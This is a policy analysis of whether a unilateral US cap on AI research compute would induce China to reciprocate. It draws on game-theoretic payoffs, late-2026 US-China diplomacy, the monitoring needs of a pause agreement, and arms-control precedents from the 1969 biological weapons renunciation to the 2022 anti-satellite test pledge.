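With matched caps, every firm more than doubles its profit, and both states face less of any shared hazard. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. That is true in this example if the alternative is a race between uncapped firms. But if the home state will keep its cap regardless, the foreign firm earns 20.5 by racing and 15 by holding back. Racing also raises its state's chance of leading from 25% to 45%.

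A foreign government would then match only if it feared the hazard a great deal. Suppose it counts its firm's profit, values leadership at 100 and loses $h$ for each unit of world effort. It gains from matching only if $h$ is above about 1.7. A home government with the same values would gain from a slight cap once $h$ passed 0.5, even if no other state matched it.

Matched caps also leave firms and governments tempted to speed up again. Any one of the four firms could raise its profit from 15 to 20.5 by increasing its effort to 24.8 while the others stayed at 10. The home government would gain by loosening its cap slightly if it valued leadership at more than $60 + 160h$, which is 92 when $h$ is 0.2 and 188 when $h$ is 0.8. The foreign government would gain by loosening its cap slightly at either value of $h$, even if it put no value on leadership beyond its firm's profit. An extra unit of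 effort helps a side with a quarter of the total more than one with three quarters, so the trailing state is harder to hold to a proportional deal.

### Would China feel less need to hurry?

An American cap would lead China to slow down only if China believes that American firms have slowed down and will stay slow, and only if it is racing mainly because it fears being left behind. If it is racing because it wants to lead, the cap gives it a chance to overtake American firms.

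Dixit's rule predicts that a trailing state will try harder when the leader eases off moderately. Fudenberg and Koh, who are more hopeful about restraint, reach a similar result for a rival that is behind. In the equilibrium of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* in which both sides pace themselves, the follower races until it catches up, and both hold back only after that. If China behaved like that follower, it would match the American cap only after catching up with the United States.

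China may be hurrying partly because its leaders fear that the United States will use AI to undermine their authority at home. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that they would have more room to take precautions if Washington assured them that it did not intend to do this. A compute cap doesn't provide that assurance, since a government could slow its research and still plan to use the results against a rival.

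An offer to slow down together may even sound threatening. In the Townhall column *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, the writer describes telling a counterpart in Beijing how long the United States and the Soviet Union took to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union". This is one remark by an unnamed person, but it suggests why American precedents for cooperation may not reassure Beijing.

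### Would a cap persuade China that AI is dangerous?

A cap could also signal to China that the danger is serious. China would have to believe that the American government knows something about the danger that China doesn't, and wouldn't hold back its own firms if the danger were small.

In the earlier calculation, the home government values leadership at 100. If only the home state caps its firms, at 12 each, the government loses 6.75 when $h$ is 0.2 and gains 2.25 when $h$ is 0.8. It would adopt such a cap only if it saw a serious hazard, so a rival could learn from the cap how the government judges the hazard.

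However, if the rival responds to the signal by capping its own firm at 12, the home government gains about 26 even when $h$ is only 0.2, because its firms save money and it keeps its 75% chance of leading. A government that thought AI was fairly safe would therefore have a reason to pretend otherwise, and a rival that understood this would discount the signal. The home state could make the signal more convincing by keeping the cap for a long time without a match, but it would take large losses while it waited.

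Chinese commentators have already drawn this kind of conclusion. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a September article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted experts who saw the American debate over slowing down as an argument about how best to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that a leader whose lead is shrinking wants everyone else to slow down, and predicted that no American company would slow down itself. Li Yong, a trade researcher, thought the companies were using talk of runaway AI to excuse large investments that had not given them an overwhelming edge.

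The article points out that Amodei asked for tighter chip controls and action against distillation in the same essay where he called for pacing, which makes the suspicion easier to understand. But a state newspaper chose these experts, and their fields are telecoms and trade, so their comments are better evidence of China's public line than of how its government assesses the risk. A binding cap would prove Ma wrong on one point, since American companies would actually have slowed down.

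Mixed motives would weaken the signal further. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) lists electricity use, lost jobs and inequality among the reasons Americans want slower AI development, and cites a poll in which 64% thought it was moving too fast. If Congress passed a cap mainly to protect jobs or the power grid, Beijing would learn little about catastrophic risk from it.

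China might be more persuaded by evidence from its own AI companies. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thinks Beijing's opposition to slowing down probably reflects geopolitics and may not last. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), he suggests that its position could change as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Beijing wouldn't need to trust Washington's motives to believe such evidence. The evidence would arrive whether or not the United States had a cap, although a cap might make Chinese officials more willing to act on it.

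### Would a working cap make matching easier?

A government that wants to slow its firms might doubt that it can. An American cap could ease that doubt in China if the Chinese government came to believe that the limit had held, that its drawbacks were tolerable, and that similar methods would work on Chinese firms.

The AI Futures Project argues that even if China didn't follow at first, experience with a domestic limit might help the United States and China set up an international one later. It recommends that the government and companies start with trials, such as a requirement to spend between 5% and 20% of compute on safety research. The Center for American Progress says that some of the groups needed to work out the details of pacing may not take it up until the American or Chinese government calls it at least a possibility. A national cap would show that the government adopting it considers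 pacing possible.

Amodei has long made a similar claim about companies, under the name "race to the top". He writes that when recruits told other firms they had chosen Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, those firms became more interested in the practice. Anthropic has also given outside evaluators employee-like access without waiting for its competitors. This may well influence other American firms, but states face no comparable pressure from recruits, since a stricter American compute cap would not draw engineers away from China.

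Methods that enforce a cap at home may also fail between countries. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors inside companies, backed by government penalties, would be enough to enforce an American rule. A foreign government is harder to check because it has physical access to its data centres and could tamper with the equipment or the supply chain. The group therefore wants better verification hardware, such as devices that monitor the network traffic between chips. A successful American cap would show that Washington could control its own firms, as Beijing probably can, but it would be weaker evidence that either government could check the other's compliance.

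### A cap that depends on a reply

The home state can change the rival's choice by making its cap conditional. For this to work, the rival must believe that the home state will keep the cap if the rival matches it and drop the cap otherwise. The foreign firm in the example then compares a profit of 15 with the 6.3 it would earn in an unrestricted race, instead of with 20.5. Its state's chance of leading is 25% either way.

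The AI Futures Project's plan comes close to this. It would tighten the American limit if China adopts similar rules and relax it if China speeds up. A gradual response requires less trust than an immediate halt, because each side could take a small step and watch what the other did.

A rival may not believe the threat to relax the cap. When $h$ is 0.8, the home government in the earlier example is 2.25 better off with a lone cap of 12 than with no cap. A rival that knew this would expect the cap to stay and could ignore the threat. When $h$ is 0.2, the government would prefer to drop the cap, so the threat is believable. This makes it difficult to use the same cap both to warn a rival about the dangers of racing and to bargain with it. If Washington convinced Beijing that it considered racing too dangerous, Beijing would be less likely to believe that Washington would start racing again.

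Simon Goldstein and Salib rely on a different threat, which is to severely restrict trade. They argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to carry out this threat to get a mutual deal.

In the example, racing would leave China no better off than accepting second place under the proportional deal, but this assumes China doesn't expect its position to improve. Suppose China thinks its unit cost of effort will soon halve, perhaps because its chip industry is catching up. It would then expect to lead 57% of the time in a race, compared with 25% under matched caps of 10. If it valued leadership at 100, it would accept the caps only if $h$ were above about 1. China has some basis for such optimism, since Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which Qi cites, put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models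 at 2.7%.

To win China over, a deal would have to offer it more than its present share or make racing less promising, as throttling does. In the example, if the home firms stay at 10, raising the foreign firm's unit cost by 25% is enough to make racing no more profitable than matching. For a foreign government that also valued leadership at 100 and could pay for as much effort as it liked, costs would have to double. If it valued leadership at 1,000, they would have to rise more than ninefold. These figures leave out the hazard, and including it would make matching more attractive. The threat of throttling could therefore persuade a government that treats AI as a valuable industry, but might not persuade one that thinks its survival depends on leading.

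Washington could probably make the threat serious for a while. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates that strict enforcement against smuggling and remote rental, combined with ending H200 export licences, would double America's compute advantage over China in 2027, from 6:1 to 12:1. By 2030 the ratio could be anywhere between 5:1 and 17:1, depending mainly on how many chips China could make for itself. Chiu (2026), in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, identifies another source of leverage. China's new immersion lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, are not ready for production, and servicing by American and allied companies is speeding up their development. Chiu argues that existing American export rules already offer a way to respond.

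A threat gives China a reason to match a US cap only if matching would prevent the punishment. If Beijing expects Washington to restrict its access to chips anyway, it may as well race and build its own. Some supporters of pacing do want those restrictions whether or not China matches. Rhodium Group summarises their view as being that the United States can risk slowing down only if controls slow China at the same time. Such controls could slow China without its agreement, but they would leave Washington with less to threaten. Washington could still offer to relax some of them, but that would strengthen China while US firms were capped.

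Amodei is in this position because he wants to keep the export controls throughout. His plan puts coordination among democracies before coordination with China, though he says the steps need not happen strictly in order. Starting with democracies would make it harder for capped research to move to an allied country. But it would do little to restrain China, and Beijing could see it as a bloc forming against China. Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* criticises this approach, arguing that risks on the scale he describes require rules that reach beyond one coalition. It proposes a United Nations process on verifying frontier AI.

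### What Washington and Beijing did in late 2026

On September 14, two days after the leaders of several AI companies called for slower development, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition would hamper global AI governance. Leicht and Singer read this as a rejection of slowing down. But Guo was responding to company executives, whom the Trump administration also opposed. Beijing has not had to respond to an American government that was limiting its own firms.

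Fears of catastrophe had by then put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's next meeting, according to Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that at the White House on September 24, Xi called for AI to remain under human control while Trump resisted curbs. They agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Amodei later praised the administration for setting up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

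In November, days before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American computing in data centres outside China. The same rule added licence requirements for five countries with a high risk of smuggling. Later that month the department put seven Southeast Asian entities on its trade blacklist. Rhodium Group calls the rule the biggest technology control of Trump's second term.

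At the Shenzhen meeting on November 19, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026; Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reported that they still agreed to establish minimum guardrails. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, neither government had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

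None of the outcomes these outlets reported was a limit on either country's compute for AI research. The American export rule affected compute most directly, and it slows China alone. The autumn's diplomacy is poor evidence on whether China would match a cap, because the United States offered no restraint to match. It does show that both governments are willing to discuss accidents and military uses. Xi's requests for coordination also suggest that Beijing is not the only obstacle, although keeping AI "under human control" need not mean developing it more slowly.

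### What monitoring has to achieve

Even two governments that preferred matched caps would need to discover cheating in time to respond. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* calculates how much time they would have. In its main example, the United States and China both stop improving their models while the trailing country is six months behind. If the trailing country secretly restarted, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. Within those 12 months, the leader must detect the project, decide what to do and restart its own research.

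The deadline gets shorter as the pause continues. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips, so their compute doubles every six months even though their models do not improve. After two years they have 16 times as much, and a secret project would catch up in 5.7 months. If inspectors need four months to find a hidden project and the leader needs two more to respond, the total of six months is short enough at the start of the pause but slightly too long two years later.

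A shorter deadline requires more monitoring, and no country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement. In Gan's example, the cost of monitoring equals the gain 18.9 months into the pause, when the deadline is 6.9 months. After that, the agreement costs more to enforce than it is worth.

| Gan's example | How long both countries can sustain the pause |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 months |
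| Both carry out matched, verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | The agreement fails from the start |

All of these are much shorter than the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and pause from 2035 to 2040. In that plan, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers may train models only in audited clusters. Gan's dates depend on the payoffs and monitoring costs he assumes, so they show the direction of each change's effect, not when a real agreement would fail. The dates may also be too optimistic. He fixes the time available to catch a cheating leader at 12 months, although more compute would also help a leader cheat faster, and his monitoring cost leaves out the military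 and commercial secrets that inspectors might learn. Even when an agreement is possible, a race by both sides remains an equilibrium.

These results create a problem for a country that caps itself first and waits for others to follow. A trailing country with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. In Gan's model, even a slowdown that preserves the lead leaves less time to catch a cheat later. A lone cap could therefore make a later agreement harder to enforce if other countries took too long to match it. Export controls would make enforcement easier by keeping the rival short of chips.

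Monitors also have to examine unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay to their model during which each side's newest capabilities stay hidden. Suppose both sides have agreed to move at half speed and one secretly moves at full speed. If its work stays hidden for six months, it gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress before the other can react. A longer delay allows a bigger secret lead, which makes cheating more attractive and restraint harder to sustain. Tests of public models would miss this lead, so inspectors would need access to internal models or a reliable account of how each firm uses its compute.

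Such an account is only as complete as its list of data centres. The AI Futures Project worries about "dark compute", meaning unmonitored chips outside the agreement, and wants governments to prevent it from building up before they need an agreement. Under a purely national cap, the auditors report to the home government, so a rival deciding whether to match the cap would have to rely on published results or its own spies. Washington could make its cap more persuasive by publishing the audits, but the AI Futures Project expects international audits to need greater access than domestic ones, and the two governments would have to agree on the auditors. Singer describes the science of verification as still in its infancy.

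A limit on the share of compute that firms use for research lets total compute keep growing, so the longer the limit lasts, the faster both countries could advance if they abandoned it. The AI Futures Project compares this unused capacity to dry tinder and warns of very rapid progress if an agreement collapsed. A matched limit on new chips or data centres would slow the build-up and give monitors more time, but both countries would give up more, because they would also have less compute for serving customers.

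## What happened when states restrained their own arms programmes first?

Rivals have sometimes followed a state that restrained its own arms programme first, most clearly in 1991, when both sides wanted to get rid of the weapons. At other times they have refused, or agreed and then cheated. No government has yet capped its AI developers' compute, so arms control offers the nearest precedents.

### Small steps, announced in advance

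In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way out of the nuclear arms race in *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He thought that each side's threats provoked new threats from the other, and that the process could also run in reverse. As Peace Magazine's *Escalation or Reconciliation* summarises the idea, one side would begin with small conciliatory moves announced in advance. Later moves could be larger and carry more risk, depending on how far the other side had reciprocated. Osgood wanted the first mover to keep enough weapons to deter an attack throughout. He called the method GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction.

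Psychologists tested parts of it with laboratory games in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Svenn Lindskold, who ran many of these experiments in the 1970s and 1980s, found that players cooperated more when the other side announced cooperative moves and then made them. Repeated conciliatory moves also built trust. But players in such games usually learn after every round what the other did and have little at stake, so the experiments are weak evidence about military programmes that a rival can hide.

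### Biological weapons, 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, limited American work on them to defence, and backed a British draft treaty to ban them. He asked for nothing in return. In *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Bidgood and Revill (2026) found no sign that the United States had discussed the decision with the Soviet Union beforehand.

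Nixon gave up little that his government thought it needed. Army tests suggested that a large biological attack could work, but the president's science advisers considered the weapons slow, unreliable and hard to store. The United States already had nuclear weapons for retaliation, and it kept its chemical weapons. Nixon was also under pressure at home and abroad over the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, so the announcement helped him politically.

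The Soviet Union had insisted that any treaty cover chemical and biological weapons together. By August 1970 American diplomats saw signs that this position was changing, and a year later the two governments submitted identical drafts of a treaty on biological weapons alone. States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, nearly two and a half years after Nixon's announcement.

The United States destroyed its biological weapons stocks and converted its facilities in full view of the press, and it invited the Soviet health minister to visit one of the facilities. These steps gave no one a way to check Soviet laboratories, and the Biological Weapons Convention provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly built a huge biological weapons programme, which President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. A Russian scholar cited by Bidgood and Revill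 thought the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances, whatever proof the United States offered.

The American nuclear arsenal probably limited the harm from this deception. Without that arsenal, the United States would have spent two decades exposed to a weapon it had given up but its rival had kept.

### The Soviet test halt, 1985–87

The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped nuclear testing for 19 months from 6 August 1985. During that time the United States carried out more than 20 tests.

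Gorbachev argued that without tests nobody could upgrade nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*. The Reagan administration objected to stopping tests for that reason, since it had begun modernising its arsenal in 1981, while the Soviet programme had slowed. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the U.S. Must Test Nuclear Weapons* argued that Moscow could do without tests for a year or two, but Washington needed them to develop warheads for use against hardened Soviet missile silos. Some officials also suspected that Gorbachev wanted to hold back Reagan's missile defence programme.

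Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had finished their tests and that a mutual halt would prevent the United States from catching up. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets to End Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* cited a British newsletter's report that NATO also believed Moscow had completed the tests for two new missiles before its halt began. If that was right, Moscow gave up little at first by halting, so the halt was weak evidence of good intentions.

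Gorbachev made matters worse by writing to Reagan only a day before he publicly announced his test moratorium. American officials dismissed the move as grandstanding. They also remembered that an earlier Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had begun a test moratorium in 1958 and abruptly abandoned it three years later. The United States then hurriedly made its own offer, inviting Soviet experts to measure an explosion in Nevada, which the Soviet news agency dismissed as a distraction.

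Compliance was easier to observe than in the biological case, because seismometers in other countries could detect most underground explosions. In December 1985 Gorbachev offered to admit American inspectors if the United States joined the halt. Time reported that the offer made the administration more interested. Inspections could have removed the doubt about cheating, but Reagan concluded the same month that the United States would have to keep testing for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons.

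The halt became harder to defend in Moscow as American tests continued. In August 1986 FBIS (1986), an American service that monitored foreign broadcasts, noted that Gorbachev was making an unusual effort to justify the halt to the Soviet public and might be facing pressure to resume testing. That December, senior officials (Zaykov, Sokolov and colleagues, 1986) proposed restarting tests after the first American explosion of 1987. Their draft resolution (Wilson Center, 1986) gave the responsible bodies one week to propose a test programme. A White House spokesman called the Soviet decision irrelevant to American policy, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Soviet N-tests to resume*.

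The Soviet Union gave up 19 months of nuclear testing, and the United States did not halt its own tests in return. The Soviet Union's image improved among the American public and US allies, and Soviet and American experts began meeting on test limits in July 1986. The two countries measured explosions together in 1988, and in 1990 they ratified two older treaties that limited the size of nuclear explosions. Bidgood and Revill think the halt helped to revive these talks, though relations were improving for other reasons too.

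### Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991–92

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, meaning short-range weapons for use on or near a battlefield. It would also take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships and attack submarines and cancel several new missiles. Bush said he would make these cuts whatever Moscow did, but he listed steps he hoped the Soviets would take. Gorbachev responded eight days later with broadly similar cuts, and Yeltsin confirmed them for Russia in January 1992.

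Both governments had strong reasons of their own to act. After the failed coup against Gorbachev in August, Washington feared that Moscow would lose control of its weapons. According to Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, Moscow shared this fear because an armed opposition movement in Azerbaijan had already tried to seize some. The Soviet economy was failing, and one official estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save 11 billion roubles. The United States had a large budget deficit. Each side had largely finished modernising its forces, and the Gulf War had shown that the United States could do more with precise conventional weapons. The American military was not an obstacle, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff first prepared a package that went even further than the one Bush announced.

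Bush also took more care over the announcement than Gorbachev had in 1985. An American diplomat briefed Gorbachev in Moscow, and Bush telephoned him before speaking on television. This may have helped, but the two men already had a good relationship and Bush was offering a lot, so nobody can tell how much.

The promises included no inspections and no starting figures, and the two sides disagreed about what they had promised. Bush and Gorbachev had said they would move some weapons to "central storage". The Americans took this to mean places far from the forces that might use the weapons, while the Russians meant any site under the department that guards nuclear weapons, including some at naval bases. In 2004 Russia said it had cut its tactical weapons by 75%, without giving the starting number. Six months later it said the promises did not bind it, and in 2018 it called them "fully relevant".

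Even so, the cuts were very large. NTI estimates that perhaps 17,000 weapons were withdrawn, while Sokov and Potter estimate reductions of at least 25,000. They estimate that the Soviet stock fell from almost 22,000 in 1991 to about 5,000 by the early 2000s. The United States gave up little that it still wanted, but it missed a chance to negotiate a binding, verified treaty on these weapons. Gorbachev had proposed one, but Washington wasn't ready to negotiate, and the Soviet Union soon ceased to exist.

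Gorbachev's reply also included another one-year halt to nuclear tests. The United States had not matched a similar 19-month halt in the 1980s. This time members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill to match it, and in October 1992 Bush signed a moratorium that the United States has kept ever since. By 1991 the Americans had finished their main build-up and no longer faced the same enemy.

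### Anti-satellite tests, 2022

In 2022 the Biden administration promised not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly from the Earth's surface straight to their target. Such a test scatters debris that can hit any country's satellites. It is also hard to hide, because other states can track the debris.

The United States gave up very little by promising not to destroy satellites in missile tests. It had shown in 2008 that it could shoot one down, and it remained free to keep its missiles and to test them without hitting anything. Many other states made the same promise, and in December 2022 a UN General Assembly resolution called on all states to do the same. Fifty-four companies from 17 countries also endorsed the promise, citing the danger and cost of debris.

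Russia and China did not join, although both had already destroyed their own satellites in tests and so had less need to test again. Russia had a competing initiative, a promise not to be the first to put weapons in space, which it has brought to the UN every year since 2014. Tong Zhao, a contributor to Bidgood and Revill's study, also blames the source of the proposal. He argues that Moscow and Beijing now resist a sensible measure more strongly if Washington proposes it than if a third country does, and suggests that states outside the rival blocs take the lead.

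### Why some rivals followed

| | Biological weapons, 1969 | Test halt, 1985 | Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 | Anti-satellite tests, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's response | Signed a treaty, then cheated | Kept testing | Made similar cuts within days | Did not join |
| Could the other side see a breach? | Hardly | Mostly | Partly | Yes |
| Value to the rival of what it would give up | Considerable, judging by its secret programme | High | Low, and falling | Probably low |
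| First mover's position | Strong nuclear arsenal | Possibly just finished a round of tests | Ahead in conventional weapons | Already had a working weapon |
| Politics on the rival's side | Military distrusted the United States | Government committed to modernising | Economic crisis and fear of losing control | Suspicion of American proposals |

How easily a restraint could be checked doesn't explain whether rivals followed it. Rivals rejected the two limits on tests, which were the easiest to check, while the cuts of 1991 went ahead with almost no means of checking them. Ease of checking mattered more for whether states kept their promises, as the biological weapons case shows.

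What the rival would have had to give up explains more about its response. In 1985 the United States wanted to go on testing nuclear weapons, so it didn't join the Soviet moratorium. In 1991 the Soviet Union had thousands of weapons that it could barely afford or guard, so it had good reason to reciprocate American cuts. The anti-satellite case shows that when relations are bad, a rival may not reciprocate even if it would give up little.

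In 1969 and 1991 the first mover promised to go ahead regardless, and the rival still responded, whereas in the four-firm example a rival does better to race than to match a cap that will stay in place anyway. The Soviet Union had little to gain by keeping its tactical weapons in 1991. It did see an advantage in biological weapons, and it raced in secret to develop them, much as the example predicts.

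The four cases above were chosen because they are well known and turned out differently, so they cannot show how often restraint succeeds, and including others would change the overall impression. In 2001 President George W. Bush offered deep nuclear cuts without a treaty, as in 1991, but Russia insisted on a treaty and got a very short one. In 2013 Russia turned down President Obama's proposal for a joint declaration of further cuts because it also wanted to discuss missile defence and conventional weapons. In 2019 Russia promised not to deploy intermediate-range missiles unless the United States did, but the promise ended in August 2025 without having won American agreement. By contrast, India and Pakistan have each refrained from nuclear testing since 1998, though no treaty requires them to.

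### What carries over to compute caps

Bidgood and Revill suggest that restraint by one side may work better once a weapon's development has levelled off. AI is still advancing quickly, so an American compute cap today would look more like the test halt of 1985 than the cuts of 1991. China, like the United States in 1985, would still be trying to catch up. It might also suspect that American firms had already got what they needed, especially if the cap began just after those firms had trained a new generation of models.

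Bidgood and Revill recommend steps that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse, so that a rival is more likely to reciprocate. That advice does not suit compute caps well, because a government that might misjudge its lead needs a cap it can lift quickly, and China could read such a cap as the Reagan administration read the test halt. Smaller steps, such as the AI Futures Project's suggested trial in which firms spend 5% of their compute on safety research, would be closer to Osgood's method. They would risk less, but would also slow AI less and give China less reason to believe that the United States was serious.

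Speed is probably the biggest difference between pausing nuclear tests and capping AI compute. Nineteen months without tests did not change the nuclear balance much, because both sides already had large arsenals. Suppose the United States had a six-month lead in AI and halted for 19 months while China did not. Measured in months of uncapped American progress, China would end up 13 months ahead if it kept its present speed, and about four months ahead if it slowed to 53% of that speed because it lacked American work to copy. If the United States limited research to 5% of compute instead of halting, it would be almost eight months behind in the first case and still about a month ahead in the second. A moderate cap could therefore preserve the American lead during a long wait for China to reciprocate only if China depends heavily on copying.

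In 1991 both presidents could order their own armed forces to give up weapons, and their governments saved money by doing so. Companies own most of the chips that a compute cap would restrict, so a government would need legal power over those companies. It would save little, because it doesn't pay for most of their research, and it might lose tax revenue and growth if slower research meant fewer sales. Firms sometimes support limits, though. The satellite companies backed the anti-satellite promise because debris threatens their business, although their support did not bring in Russia or China. AI firms might also back a cap that spared them an expensive race.

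Training a model also leaves no sign as clear as the seismic waves or radioactive debris from a nuclear test. From outside, a data centre that trains a new model can look much like one that serves customers, just as a laboratory that makes vaccines can look like one that makes weapons. A large data centre is harder to hide than a laboratory, but the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which is a reason not to treat a signature as proof of compliance.

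Some of the diplomatic lessons apply to compute caps. Washington could tell Beijing about a cap privately before announcing it and explain exactly what it covered. It could also ask a country outside the rivalry to propose the international version. The test halt helped to start technical work on measuring explosions, which lends some support to the AI Futures Project's hope that an unmatched cap could prepare the way for a later agreement. But that work took about five years to lead to ratified treaties, many times longer than the present American lead in AI.
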